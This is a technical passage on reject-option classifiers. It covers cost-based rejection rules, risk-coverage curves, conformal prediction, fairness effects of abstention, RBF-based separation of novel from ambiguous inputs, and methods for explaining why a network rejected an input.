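Errors often have different costs. The general rule, according to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), is to reject an input when every possible label has a higher expected cost than rejection. Suppose a missed drone costs 1, a bird mistaken for a drone costs 0.1 and a rejection costs 0.05. The network should then reject any object whose probability of being a drone is between 0.05 and 0.5. It should reject an object that is 90 per cent likely to be a bird, but label an object "drone" if it is only 60 per cent likely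 to be one.

These costs can be hard to state. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a system that disengages a car's autopilot.

### Scores that are not probabilities

Chow's rule needs a calibrated probability, but an RBF response measures distance. A response of 0.7 does not mean a 70 per cent chance of being right, so Cramer and Allen's usual threshold of 0.7 is not equivalent to Chow's threshold for a rejection cost of 0.3, even though the numbers match. Doubling the length scale of a trained RBF layer raises a response of 0.7 to 0.91 without changing the input, its features or the predicted class.

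Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.3. If 95 per cent of answers with a response near 0.7 are right, answering at that level has an expected cost of 0.05. Rejecting slightly weaker responses would then cost 0.3, while answering them would cost little more than 0.05 on average. Engineers can check this by counting how often answers are right at each level of response on labelled examples. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that the score only has to rank inputs correctly, since the threshold can be set from these counts.

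Even a network with perfect probabilities for its known classes can accept unfamiliar inputs that it should reject. Suppose an object has a probability of 0.0495 of being a drone, 0.0005 of being a bird and 0.95 of being a balloon. A network trained only on drones and birds divides the first two numbers by their sum and gives "drone" a probability of 0.99. Chow's rule accepts this answer but rejects an object that is certainly either a drone or a bird, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) proves that a fixed threshold on the top class probability can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions in such cases.

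A better rule adds a term for novelty. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, show that the cheapest policy is to reject when

r(x) + (a − b) × [π/(1 − π)] × g(x) > c

Here r(x) is the expected cost of answering x if x is familiar, and a is the cost of answering an unfamiliar input. Rejecting an unfamiliar input costs b, and rejecting a familiar input costs c. The share of unfamiliar inputs is π, and g(x) is how many times as likely x is among unfamiliar inputs as among familiar ones. If π is zero, the novelty term disappears and Chow's rule remains.

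Suppose a is 1, both kinds of rejection cost 0.3, and the network has a 2 per cent chance of error on a familiar input. If π is 1 per cent, the network should reject an input when g(x) is above 40. If π is 10 per cent, the threshold falls to 3.6. Whether to reject an input at a given distance from the training data therefore depends partly on where the network is used.

Nobody can compute g(x) exactly, because that would require knowing how unfamiliar inputs are distributed, so distance and density scores are used as substitutes. Franc and colleagues recommend combining such a score with a separate estimate of the chance of error. In a test on synthetic data, they required each method to accept at least 70 per cent of familiar inputs and at most 20 per cent of unfamiliar ones. With the combined score, the error rate on accepted familiar inputs was 13.3 per cent, compared with 15.7 per cent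 for a single score with the same AUROC of 0.88.

### Risk-coverage curves

Engineers who cannot state the costs can plot a risk-coverage curve, which shows the error rate on accepted inputs against coverage. Each threshold is one point on the curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv used softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 and chose thresholds for several target error rates.

| Target error rate | Coverage on test pictures | Error rate on accepted test pictures |
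|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |

Without rejection, the network got about 6.5 per cent of pictures wrong. At the 1 per cent target, it rejected 21 per cent of the pictures, nearly three-quarters of which it would have classified correctly. The returns also diminished, since tightening the target from 2 to 1 per cent meant rejecting another 6.1 per cent of the pictures, and the network would have got only about 9 per cent of those wrong. By Chow's reasoning, this step is worthwhile only if a rejection does less than about 0.09 times as much harm as an error.

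The curve also shows which score ranks inputs better. On ImageNet at 60 per cent coverage, the error rate was 10 per cent with softmax confidence and more than 20 per cent with Monte Carlo dropout.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

A threshold that gives 1 per cent errors on a sample may do worse on new inputs, because the sample may have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv allow for this with a set of labelled examples that the network did not train on. For each threshold they try, they count the accepted examples, m, and the errors among them, k. They then find the error rate b for which

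[sum from j = 0 to k of C(m, j) b^j (1 − b)^(m − j)] = δ

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from m. If the true error rate were b, a sample with k or fewer errors would occur with probability δ. The true rate is therefore below b with probability of at least 1 − δ. Because the method tries several thresholds, it divides δ among them.

With no errors, the equation simplifies to (1 − b)^m = δ. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1 per cent with 99.9 per cent probability at a single threshold, engineers would need 688 accepted examples without an error. For an error rate of at most 10⁻⁹, they would need about 7 billion.

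Geifman and El-Yaniv used a δ of 0.001 for the results in the table, and the error rate on the test pictures stayed below the guaranteed limit each time. On ImageNet, they guaranteed that the correct label would be among the network's five best guesses for 98 per cent of accepted pictures, while accepting almost 60 per cent of all pictures. *Learn then Test* (2021) also sets a rejection threshold on ImageNet with a binomial bound of this kind. Such a guarantee applies to the average error rate over accepted inputs, so the rate can be much higher for some kinds of input.

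### Conformal prediction as a rejection rule

Conformal prediction returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single answer. It starts with a score for how strange an input would be if it had a given label, such as its distance from that class's centroid. Suppose engineers compute this score for 99 labelled calibration examples, using each example's true class. For a new object, they measure the distance to the drone centroid and calculate

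p(drone) = (1 + [number of calibration distances at least as large]) / 100

They do the same for "bird", then keep every label whose p-value is above a chosen level ε. If ε is 0.05, a label stays in the set when at least five calibration distances are as large as the new one.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) turns these sets into a rejection rule for two classes. The network answers if the set has one label, rejects the object as ambiguous if the set has both, and rejects it as novel if the set is empty. A balloon further from both centroids than any calibration example would have a p-value of 0.01 for each class, and its set would be empty.

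The method guarantees that the set contains the right label with probability of at least 1 − ε, whatever the distribution of the data. This does not mean that accepted answers are wrong at a rate of ε. Two-label sets always contain the right label and empty sets never do, so the remaining errors all fall on single-label sets:

error rate of accepted answers = (ε − [share of empty sets]) / [share of single-label sets]

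If ε is 0.05 and 2 per cent of prediction sets are empty and 80 per cent contain a single label, the error rate among single-label sets is 3.75 per cent. At the same ε, if no sets are empty and only 50 per cent contain a single label, it is 10 per cent. The formula is exact if each true label arrives before the next prediction. With a fixed calibration set, it needs a correction that Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues say earlier studies left out.

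Some coverage levels may be impossible to achieve. In one test, at most 40 per cent of the prediction sets had a single label, so the rule rejected at least 60 per cent of inputs at every ε.

The guarantee also limits false alarms, since at most a share ε of familiar inputs can produce an empty set. But it does not limit how many balloons get a single label, which depends on the score. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) describes a common score based on the gap between class probabilities. If a softmax network gives a balloon a 0.98 probability of being a drone, that score would make it look like an ordinary drone.

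### The assumption behind the guarantees

All these guarantees assume that future inputs resemble the calibration data. Geifman and El-Yaniv assume independent draws from one fixed distribution. Conformal prediction needs a slightly weaker condition, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the examples is equally likely. Even familiar data can break both conditions. For instance, 5,000 video frames from one landing contain far less information than 5,000 images from separate landings.

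A threshold's error guarantee assumes that inputs come from the same distribution as the data used to set it, so out-of-distribution inputs can raise the error rate above the guaranteed level. Suppose a threshold guarantees 1 per cent errors at 78 per cent coverage on drones and birds, but the network also accepts half of all balloons. The error rate on accepted inputs rises to 1.6 per cent if balloons make up 1 per cent of inputs, and to 7.6 per cent if they make up 10 per cent.

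Newer methods still assume that the calibration sample comes from the distribution the system will meet in use. *Locus* (Barreto, de Castro and colleagues, 2026), for example, limits how often a system accepts a prediction that turns out to be badly wrong. It can raise its estimate of the likely loss where the nearest training examples are far away, which is a form of distance awareness, but its guarantee still depends on that assumption.

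### False alarms and the base rate

Suppose a network receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 (1 per cent) are unfamiliar. Its detector rejects 95 per cent of the unfamiliar inputs and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the familiar ones. It therefore rejects 95 unfamiliar inputs and 495 familiar ones, so only 16 per cent of its 590 rejections are correct. The network still accepts the other 5 unfamiliar inputs.

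The table shows the same detector with other shares of unfamiliar inputs. The highest share is at the lower end of the range Liu and colleagues estimated for bacterial DNA.

| Unfamiliar share | Rejections | Correct rejections | Unfamiliar inputs accepted | Unfamiliar share of accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 518 | 19 (4%) | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 590 | 95 (16%) | 5 | 0.05% |
| 10% | 1,400 | 950 (68%) | 50 | 0.6% |
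| 60% | 5,900 | 5,700 (97%) | 300 | 7.3% |

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, nearly every rejection is a false alarm, and reviewers may stop taking rejections seriously. Most rejections are correct when unfamiliar inputs are common, but the network's predictions on the inputs it accepts are then less reliable.

This detector has an AUROC of 0.99, as in the earlier bell-curve example. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90, roughly SNGP's score on CIFAR-100 pictures, would have to reject about 4,350 inputs to catch the same 95, and 2 per cent of those rejections would be correct.

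Narasimhan and colleagues cite evidence that standard detectors tend to reject familiar inputs that the network would have misclassified, so some of the 495 false alarms would prevent errors.

### Setting the threshold

A threshold must account for how serious each kind of error is, how many rejections the fallback can handle and the expected share of unfamiliar inputs. Narasimhan and colleagues combine these factors in one optimisation problem. Engineers choose how much a missed unfamiliar input matters compared with an ordinary mistake, then minimise the weighted total of the two while keeping rejections within a set limit.

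Suppose reviewers can handle only 300 of the 10,000 inputs. Engineers would have to loosen the threshold of the detector with an AUROC of 0.99 until it rejected only about 2 per cent of familiar inputs. It would then catch about 90 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs instead of 95. If missing five more could cause a crash, it would be better to hire more reviewers or improve the detector.

The budget also holds only if the share of unfamiliar inputs stays the same. If it rose to 10 per cent, the same threshold would produce nearly 1,100 rejections. A hospital that installs a new scanner could see such a jump in one day, so the fallback needs spare capacity or a way to stop the system.

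The cost of a rejection includes the fallback's mistakes. If an error costs 1, a review costs 0.05 in time, and reviewers get 10 per cent of the rejected cases wrong, then a rejection costs 0.15 on average. Reviewers may do worse on rejected cases than on ordinary ones, because rejected cases are often harder, so engineers should measure reviewers' accuracy on the inputs the network actually rejects.

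### Unequal rejection across groups

Rejection can raise average accuracy while lowering it for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five data sets in which networks tend to rely on a misleading cue. They had the networks reject more inputs and measured the accuracy of the accepted answers for each group.

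Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to identify hair colour and gender was the misleading cue, accuracy fell in the group where it was lowest to begin with. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rejecting half the inputs raised accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent in the worst group but from 77 to 95 per cent in the next worst, widening the gap between them from 12 to 20 percentage points.

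In one of the data sets, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may be undiagnosed and most in need of detection. For the worst group in this data set, rejecting more inputs sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

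Rejection can lower accuracy for a group if the network is confidently wrong about it. Jones and colleagues give each answer a margin, which equals the confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A threshold of 1 rejects every answer with a margin between −1 and 1. Suppose the margins in one group follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Rejection then raises accuracy from 84 to 96 per cent. In a second group, with a mean of −0.5 and the same spread, accuracy falls from 31 to 18 per cent, because most of the remaining answers are confident mistakes. The network also answers a smaller share of the second group, 38 per cent compared with 52. Jones and colleagues prove that for symmetric margin distributions of a common type, including bell curves, rejection raises accuracy if it starts above 50 per cent and lowers it if it starts below.

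Training the network to minimise its loss on the worst group greatly reduced the problem. Accuracy was similar across groups before any inputs were rejected, and rejection improved it in all of them. But this method requires group labels for the training data, and engineers may not know which groups matter.

Another approach is to reject predictions that look unfair as well as uncertain ones. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) tested this on predictions of whether people had high or low incomes, with classifiers answering 80 per cent of cases. Rejecting only uncertain predictions raised the accuracy of one type of classifier from 78 to 83 per cent. But it also widened the gap between white men and black women in how often the classifier wrongly predicted a low income, to 40 percentage points. The fair version also compared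 predictions with the incomes of similar people, both white men and others. It reduced the largest gap between groups to 20 points, with an accuracy of 80 per cent.

Neither study tested a distance-based score. Members of a small group will often be further from the nearest training example, so a distance-based rule would probably reject them more often. Rejection could protect them from confident mistakes but would send more of them to the fallback. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) likewise warns that confidence-based rejection has a disparate impact on small subgroups.

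Unequal rejection may also be unlawful. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) analyse hypothetical credit and reoffending cases under UK law. They argue that a neutral-looking threshold can discriminate if it sends some groups to slower, less consistent human decisions more often than others. They think it is legally safer to show the prediction with a warning than to withhold it, but are uncertain whether the warning would lead to better decisions.

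## Can a network say why it rejected an input?

A person who receives a rejected image may want to know whether it is novel or ambiguous, since novelty calls for more training data and ambiguity for a better sensor or a second look. They may also want to know which features caused the rejection. RBF networks can separate novelty from ambiguity with two simple scores, but finding those features requires other methods.

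### Two scores

The rule that Cramer and Allen propose starts with the responses of the RBF units, one for each class. The largest response, r_max, is the network's confidence, and it shows how close the input is to the nearest centroid. A second score, which they call the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), compares that response with all of them:

SNR = r_max / [sum of r_c over all classes c]

Both thresholds are usually 0.7. If the confidence is below its threshold, the network rejects the input as novel. If the confidence is high enough but the SNR is too low, it rejects the input as ambiguous. With two classes, an SNR of at least 0.7 means the weaker response is at most 0.43 times the stronger one. The table applies the rule to four objects.

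| Position of the object | Drone response | Bird response | SNR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the drone centroid | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | Classified as a drone |
| Close to both centroids | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.52 | Rejected as ambiguous |
| Far from both | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.95 | Rejected as novel |
| At a middling distance from both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Rejected as novel |

The object far from both centroids has a high SNR only because one tiny response is much larger than the other, so the SNR means little when the confidence is low.

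Cramer and Allen describe the SNR inconsistently. Their text calls it the squared ratio of the best response to the sum of all the other responses. Their formula, given above, has no square and includes the best response in the sum. The version in the text would not work with a threshold of 0.7. With two classes, the best response is never smaller than the other one, so the squared ratio is never below 1 and the network would accept even an object equally close to both centroids. They probably used the formula. If they also squared its result, a threshold of 0.7 would be much stricter, because the weaker of two responses could be at most 0.20 times the stronger one.

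They also compute both scores for a softmax network and conclude that it struggles to separate the two types of uncertainty. This result was almost unavoidable, because softmax probabilities sum to one and the SNR formula therefore returns the softmax confidence again. The version of the formula in the text gives [p/(1 − p)]², where p is the confidence, and this adds no information either. A fairer comparison would have given the softmax network a separate measure of novelty, as DDU does with feature density.

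### When the rule gives the wrong reason

The last object in the table is equally close to both centroids, so it may well be ambiguous, but the rule rejects it as novel. This could be common, because training pushes the classes apart. Suppose that typical drones lie exactly on the drone centroid and that typical birds get a response of r from the drone unit. An ambiguous object with features halfway between the two is half as far from the drone centroid as a typical bird. The exponent in the RBF formula depends on the squared distance, so it is a quarter as large, and the object's response is

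r^(1/4)

If r is 0.01, the drone unit's response to the halfway object is 0.32. If the bird unit responds equally weakly, the network rejects the object as novel. For the response to reach 0.7, r would have to be at least 0.24, but the training loss penalises such a fairly strong drone response to typical birds. The network therefore becomes more likely to mistake an ambiguous object for a novel one as it gets better at separating drones from birds.

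The features of real ambiguous inputs need not lie halfway between two centroids. Cramer and Allen report that confidence separated pictures of clothing from both clean and ambiguous digits, so many of their ambiguous digits must have stayed closer to a centroid than the clothing did. Conversely, the rule will wrongly label an unfamiliar object such as a balloon as ambiguous if feature collapse places it close to both the drone and bird centroids.

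Engineers could reduce these mistakes by using a lower threshold for novelty. For example, they could label an input as novel only if the network's confidence is below 0.3, and reject inputs between 0.3 and 0.7 without giving a reason. The network would reject the same inputs as before but give fewer wrong reasons. Engineers would still have to check on labelled examples that 0.3 was a sensible choice.

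### The experiment on digits and clothing

Cramer and Allen trained two convolutional networks on MNIST digits, one with a softmax output and an equivalent one with RBF units. They tested both on new, clean digits and on two kinds of image that were not in the training data. Dirty-MNIST contains computer-generated digits that are ambiguous to varying degrees, and Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

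| Test images | Network | Accuracy without rejection | Rejected | Accuracy on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | Softmax | 98.9% | 1.1% | 99.3% |
| Clean digits | RBF | 98.6% | 14.1% | 99.8% |
| Ambiguous digits | Softmax | 72.8% | 24.9% | 80.3% |
| Ambiguous digits | RBF | 64.6% | 80.8% | 87.4% |
| Clothing | Softmax | No correct label | 80.0% | No correct label |
| Clothing | RBF | No correct label | 99.9% | No correct label |

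The RBF network accepted only about 10 of 10,000 pictures of clothing, while the softmax network accepted 2,000 and labelled purses, trousers and shoes as digits.

The RBF network also rejected far more clean digits than the softmax network. Out of 10,000, the softmax network would reject 110 and get about 69 of the rest wrong, while the RBF network would reject 1,410 and get about 17 wrong. That is about 25 extra rejections for each error avoided. About 91 per cent of the clean digits the RBF network rejected would have received the right label. On clean digits alone, the extra rejections are worthwhile only if an error is more than about 25 times as harmful as a rejection.

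The results for ambiguous digits are harder to judge. The RBF network accepted only 19 per cent of these images, compared with 75 per cent for the softmax network, but it was more accurate on the ones it accepted. Some of the digits are barely ambiguous, so rejecting all of them would not be ideal.

The experiment's main weakness is that it does not compare the networks at equal coverage. Both used a confidence threshold of 0.7, but an RBF response of 0.7 is not equivalent to a softmax probability of 0.7. With a higher threshold, the softmax network could have rejected 14.1 per cent of clean digits, as the RBF network did. It would then have rejected more clothing and probably made fewer errors on digits. It might still not have matched the RBF network, since Cramer and Allen found that the softmax network gave some clothing a confidence of 100 per cent. But the experiment does not show how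 much of the difference comes from the RBF units and how much from 0.7 being a stricter threshold for the RBF network.

Clothing looks nothing like digits, although Cramer and Allen call the data sets a difficult pair. Handwritten letters would have been a harder test of novelty detection.

Some of the network's reasons were also wrong. Cramer and Allen note that it rejected many 4s as out-of-distribution, although its training data included thousands of them. A reviewer who was told that a 4 was novel would look for the wrong problem. Cramer and Allen suggest that all the digits occupy a small region of the space of possible images, so it is hard to find centroids that separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Another possible explanation is that people write 4 with either an open or a closed top, and one centroid may not be close to both.

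They acknowledge that they still need to formalise the distinction between the two types of uncertainty, and that having to set two thresholds makes the method harder to apply to new problems.

### Can the two types of uncertainty be separated?

The RBF rule is one of many attempts to measure ambiguity and novelty separately. A common alternative uses several predictions for the same input, such as those of an ensemble, and measures uncertainty by entropy. The entropy of a prediction is −[sum of p ln p over all classes], which is zero when one class has a probability of 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. The total then splits into two parts:

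entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement between them

The average entropy is meant to capture ambiguity, and the disagreement is meant to capture a lack of relevant training data. Suppose two networks both give "drone" a probability of 0.5. The total is 0.693, all of it from the average entropy, so the input looks ambiguous. If one network instead gives "drone" 0.98 and the other gives it 0.02, the average probability is still 0.5 and the total is still 0.693. But the average entropy is now 0.098 and the disagreement is 0.595, so the input looks novel.

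In practice, the two parts tend to rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* computed both for twelve methods on ImageNet and found rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 would mean that both parts put the images in exactly the same order. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, points out that, as a result, the estimates of ambiguity detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the estimates of epistemic uncertainty did. It recommends starting from a practical task, such as deciding when to abstain, and choosing whichever estimate works best for it.

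Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet's training data, so a network has less experience of them. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* estimates that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a theorem that valid estimates must be highly correlated on complex data where noise and difficulty occur together. A better test is whether the estimate of epistemic uncertainty also tracks the actual ambiguity. The paper found that this correlation was 0.985 for a pretrained network and 0.312 for one trained from scratch. Pretrained features may therefore help to detect unfamiliar inputs without helping to explain why the network is uncertain.

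Using two unrelated measures for novelty and ambiguity looks more promising than the RBF rule, which derives both scores from the same set of distances. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* measured ambiguity by how much human annotators disagreed about an image. Mahalanobis distance was uncorrelated with this disagreement, as a pure measure of novelty should be, and its correlation with the uncertainty of an ordinary softmax network was only 0.15. Part of its success at detecting unfamiliar images came from tuning on the same kinds and strength of distortion as in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the distortion became stronger. Even so, the low correlation supports using distance for novelty and class probabilities for ambiguity.

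### A test with known answers

Human disagreement is only a rough guide to ambiguity, and real data do not come with a correct value for epistemic uncertainty. To avoid this problem, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, took the inputs from 13 real data sets and replaced the target values with values from random functions plus noise. Because they knew how the functions and noise were generated, they could calculate how uncertain a prediction should be at every input. They compared these values with the estimates of 17 methods.

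When epistemic uncertainty was defined as the spread of the functions that remained plausible given the training data, the true values of the two uncertainties were themselves correlated, at 0.42 on average. The correlation between the estimates was 0.46 for a version of SNGP that also estimates noise and 0.36 for a deep ensemble. After adjusting for differences between data sets, SNGP's estimates were only 0.04 more correlated than the true values, and the ensemble's were 0.07 less correlated. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that, at least by this definition, the two uncertainties are mixed less severely than earlier work suggested.

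The result was worse under the definition they prefer, which also counts the network's own error:

epistemic uncertainty = [spread of the plausible functions] + [average of those functions − network's prediction]²

A network that fits its training data badly can be far from the average of the plausible functions without its uncertainty reflecting this. Every method tracked the spread better than it tracked this total. When the total was the target, the excess correlation rose to 0.17 for SNGP and 0.10 for the ensemble.

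SNGP was nevertheless one of the two best methods at estimating both types of uncertainty. Spectral normalisation also helped methods that compute epistemic uncertainty from one network's features, raising their correlation with the true total uncertainty by about 0.1. This is better evidence that preserving distances helps than the image tests, where spectral normalisation made little difference. But all the tasks were regression (predicting a number), so the results may not carry over to classifiers of drones and birds.

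A distance-aware network can miss inputs that are new but not far from the training data. In a further test, Wizgall and colleagues trained the methods on chemical measurements of white wine and used the methods' epistemic uncertainty to detect red wine. SNGP had an AUROC of 0.976, but simple Mahalanobis distance did slightly better, at 0.982. They then selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The red wines still had unusual combinations of measurements, and a classifier trained on both colours could tell the two colours apart with an AUROC of 0.954. SNGP's AUROC fell to 0.547, close to guessing, and the ensemble did best, at 0.666. A low distance therefore does not rule out novelty as the reason for a mistake.

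### Training a network on ambiguity

Networks usually train on a single label for each input, which contains no direct information about ambiguity. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of a network to predict the network's errors and another to predict ambiguity in the labels, for example from disagreements between annotators. This greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks, without making the predictions less accurate.

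The method depends on having the right labels. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) found that its ambiguity estimates tracked human disagreement only on data sets that recorded it. For a medical system, this could mean asking several radiologists to label each scan and keeping all their answers, not just the majority view. Cramer and Allen trained only on clean digits, so their network had no ambiguous examples to learn from.

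Separating epistemic uncertainty from ambiguity may also become harder as networks grow. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites evidence that epistemic uncertainty can vanish in large models, which leaves total uncertainty reflecting little except ambiguity. A reviewer would then see "ambiguous" given as the reason for almost every rejection.

### Finding the features responsible

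An RBF network can calculate exactly how much each coordinate of the feature space contributes to an input's squared distance from a centroid, because the squared distance is a sum over those coordinates. For example, coordinate 37 might account for 60 per cent of the total. This would mean nothing to a reviewer, because coordinate 37 has no name and may respond to several things in the image.

Artelt and colleagues explain a rejection in terms of the original inputs instead. Their method works with any classifier and rejection rule because it only needs to observe which inputs the system rejects. It makes many slightly altered copies of the rejected input and records whether the system rejects each one. It then trains a simple model, such as a decision tree, to predict these outcomes. This local surrogate approximates the rejection rule near the rejected input.

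The surrogate can provide two kinds of explanation. Feature importance lists the features the tree relies on most. A counterfactual describes a small change to the input that would make the tree accept it, for example "the system would have answered if the blood glucose reading had been 5 instead of 9". Several changes may have the same effect, so a counterfactual does not identify a unique cause.

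Artelt and colleagues tested whether the explanations were right by creating rejections with a known cause. They used four tables of wine and medical data with three types of classifier, none of them a neural network. They added noise to a random 30 per cent of the features and selected the inputs that the system rejected as a result. They then measured recall, the share of the disturbed features that each explanation included.

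Average recall was between 0.18 and 0.58 for feature importance and between 0.04 and 0.50 for counterfactuals, so the explanations included about half the disturbed features at best, and usually fewer. They were short by design, which limited their recall. In the breast cancer data, noise affected nine of the 30 features, so an explanation that listed two could have a recall of at most 0.22. A short explanation might still include the features that mattered most, since some of the noise may not have affected the rejection. But recall also doesn't account for features that an explanation wrongly includes.

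A more serious problem is that the surrogate may accept an input that was rejected by the system it is supposed to explain. In a separate test without added noise, the tree also rejected the original input in at least 78 per cent of cases for most combinations of data and classifier, but in only 31 per cent for a nearest-neighbour classifier on liver fibrosis data. In the other 69 per cent, the tree was used to explain the rejection of an input that it would have accepted.

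### Explanations with a guarantee

For simpler models, an explanation can come with a proof that it matches the model. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, present a method of this kind, called MINABRO, for linear classifiers with two classes. These compute a single score,

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

and reject an input if the score lies between two thresholds, t₋ and t₊. Such a rule rejects inputs near the decision boundary, so it detects ambiguity but not novelty.

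MINABRO looks for the smallest set of features that is enough to guarantee the rejection. If those features keep their values, the score must stay between the thresholds whatever values the others take within their allowed ranges. Suppose a classifier uses an object's speed, wing movement and brightness, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with

s = 2 × speed − 2 × wing movement + 0.2 × brightness − 0.1

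A high score indicates a drone, a low score indicates a bird, and the classifier rejects scores between −0.5 and 0.5. An object with a speed of 0.6, wing movement of 0.5 and brightness of 0.5 has a score of 0.2, so the classifier rejects it. If speed and wing movement stay fixed, changing the brightness can only move the score between 0.1 and 0.3. Speed and wing movement together therefore guarantee the rejection, though no single feature does. The classifier rejects the object because its speed suggests a drone while its wing movement suggests a bird.

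With hundreds of features, checking every set of features would take too long. For each feature, MINABRO calculates how far the score could rise or fall if that feature varied freely. It then uses a standard optimisation program to find the fewest features that must be fixed to keep the highest possible score below t₊ and the lowest above t₋. The program took between 1.5 and 167 milliseconds on average for rejected inputs from ten data sets, while an older method with the same guarantee of correctness took between 0.2 and 65 seconds.

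A correct explanation can still be too long to be useful. For breast cancer data, two of the 30 features were enough to explain a rejection, while explanations for diabetes data included all eight features. Images of handwritten 3s and 8s had the longest explanations, which needed an average of 533 of the 784 pixels, though that average comes from only about three rejected digits. In one example, MINABRO highlighted 417 pixels. Fernandes and Rocha warn that such pixels may lie outside the visible strokes of the digit.

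There is a proof that no valid explanation can be shorter than MINABRO's, but one reported result conflicts with it. On heart disease data, MINABRO's explanations of rejections contain 6.84 features on average, and the older method's contain 6.61. If the two methods explained rejections of the same patients, the proof and these averages cannot both be right. On other data sets, the older method's explanations were the same length or longer, as the proof requires.

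Fernandes and Rocha also tested Anchors, a popular method that looks for a short rule by sampling altered inputs. Its explanations for the rejected digits contained an average of zero pixels, so they gave a reviewer no information. Fernandes and Rocha hope to extend MINABRO to neural networks by using it on a linear surrogate. The proof would then apply only to the surrogate, which may disagree with the network, as the decision trees did in the tests by Artelt and colleagues.

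Engineers can also design the rejection rule from the start to give a readable reason. In the fair classifier by Lenders and colleagues, a rejection for suspected unfairness comes with a rule about the group concerned. In their hypothetical example, 90 per cent of black people with a master's degree are predicted to have a low income, compared with 40 per cent of others with the same degree. The system can show a reviewer this difference and the similar cases it used to check the prediction. This works because race and education, unlike pixels, are named inputs.

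### Explaining rejected images

Researchers have looked inside image networks for concepts that people can recognise, such as fins or water. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-Of-Distribution Detectors* (2022) uses these concepts to explain why a detector accepts some images and rejects others. The method scores an image on each concept and compares the scores with the average for familiar images of the predicted class. In one example, a network classifies several images as dolphins, but the detector treats some of them as unfamiliar. A chart shows where each image's concept scores differ from those of a typical dolphin. The chart can also help explain the detector's mistakes, such as rejecting a genuine dolphin.

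According to the paper, heatmaps, the most common way to explain an image classifier, may not be enough to explain why a network rejected an input. They highlight the pixels that influenced a prediction, but the heatmaps for familiar and unfamiliar images can look alike. For example, if a network labels a balloon "drone", the heatmap might highlight the balloon's round outline without showing that drones in the training data also had rotors.

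*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) measures how much each concept contributed to a prediction. Heatmaps show where each concept appears in the image, and examples from the data show what it represents. The method summarises the typical patterns of contributions for a class as prototypes. An image with an unusual pattern is a candidate for rejection, and comparing it with the prototypes shows why. For the balloon, this could reveal that the network relied on the outline but found no rotors. Both concept methods still fail if feature collapse has removed the relevant differences.

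Suhail, Afroz and Sethi (2025), in *TIE*, instead try to show what a network has learned about each class. They add a "garbage" class, which at first contains only random noise. After each round of training, a second network generates images that the classifier should assign to each class. Generated images with unusually high uncertainty go into the garbage class for the next round. Over time, the remaining images become recognisable examples of their classes. In use, the classifier rejects an input if it falls into the garbage class or if its uncertainty is above a threshold.

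Suhail and colleagues report that networks trained on handwritten digits or clothing detect images from other data sets almost perfectly. The generated images could help an engineer notice that a network represents a drone as just a dark blob. But they are the same for every input, so they do not show why the network rejected a particular image.

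## Does distance awareness make a network interpretable?

Cramer and Allen call their network interpretable because it gives good uncertainty estimates and places similar inputs close together in feature space, but their experiments involved no human users. Other researchers set a higher standard. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) requires an interpretable system to describe its decisions simply, in terms that mean something to the user. The description must also match the system's actual reasoning, so that a person could follow how it computed its output. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) adds the practical test that someone who understands a system should be able to predict its decisions from the information it uses. Engineers also need to be able to correct the system.

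Uncertainty that rises with distance from the training data helps people predict which inputs a network will reject. Someone who knows that the training data contained only drones and birds can expect the network to reject a balloon, provided that its features distinguish balloons from drones. But it does not help them predict whether the network will classify a blurred object as a drone or a bird.

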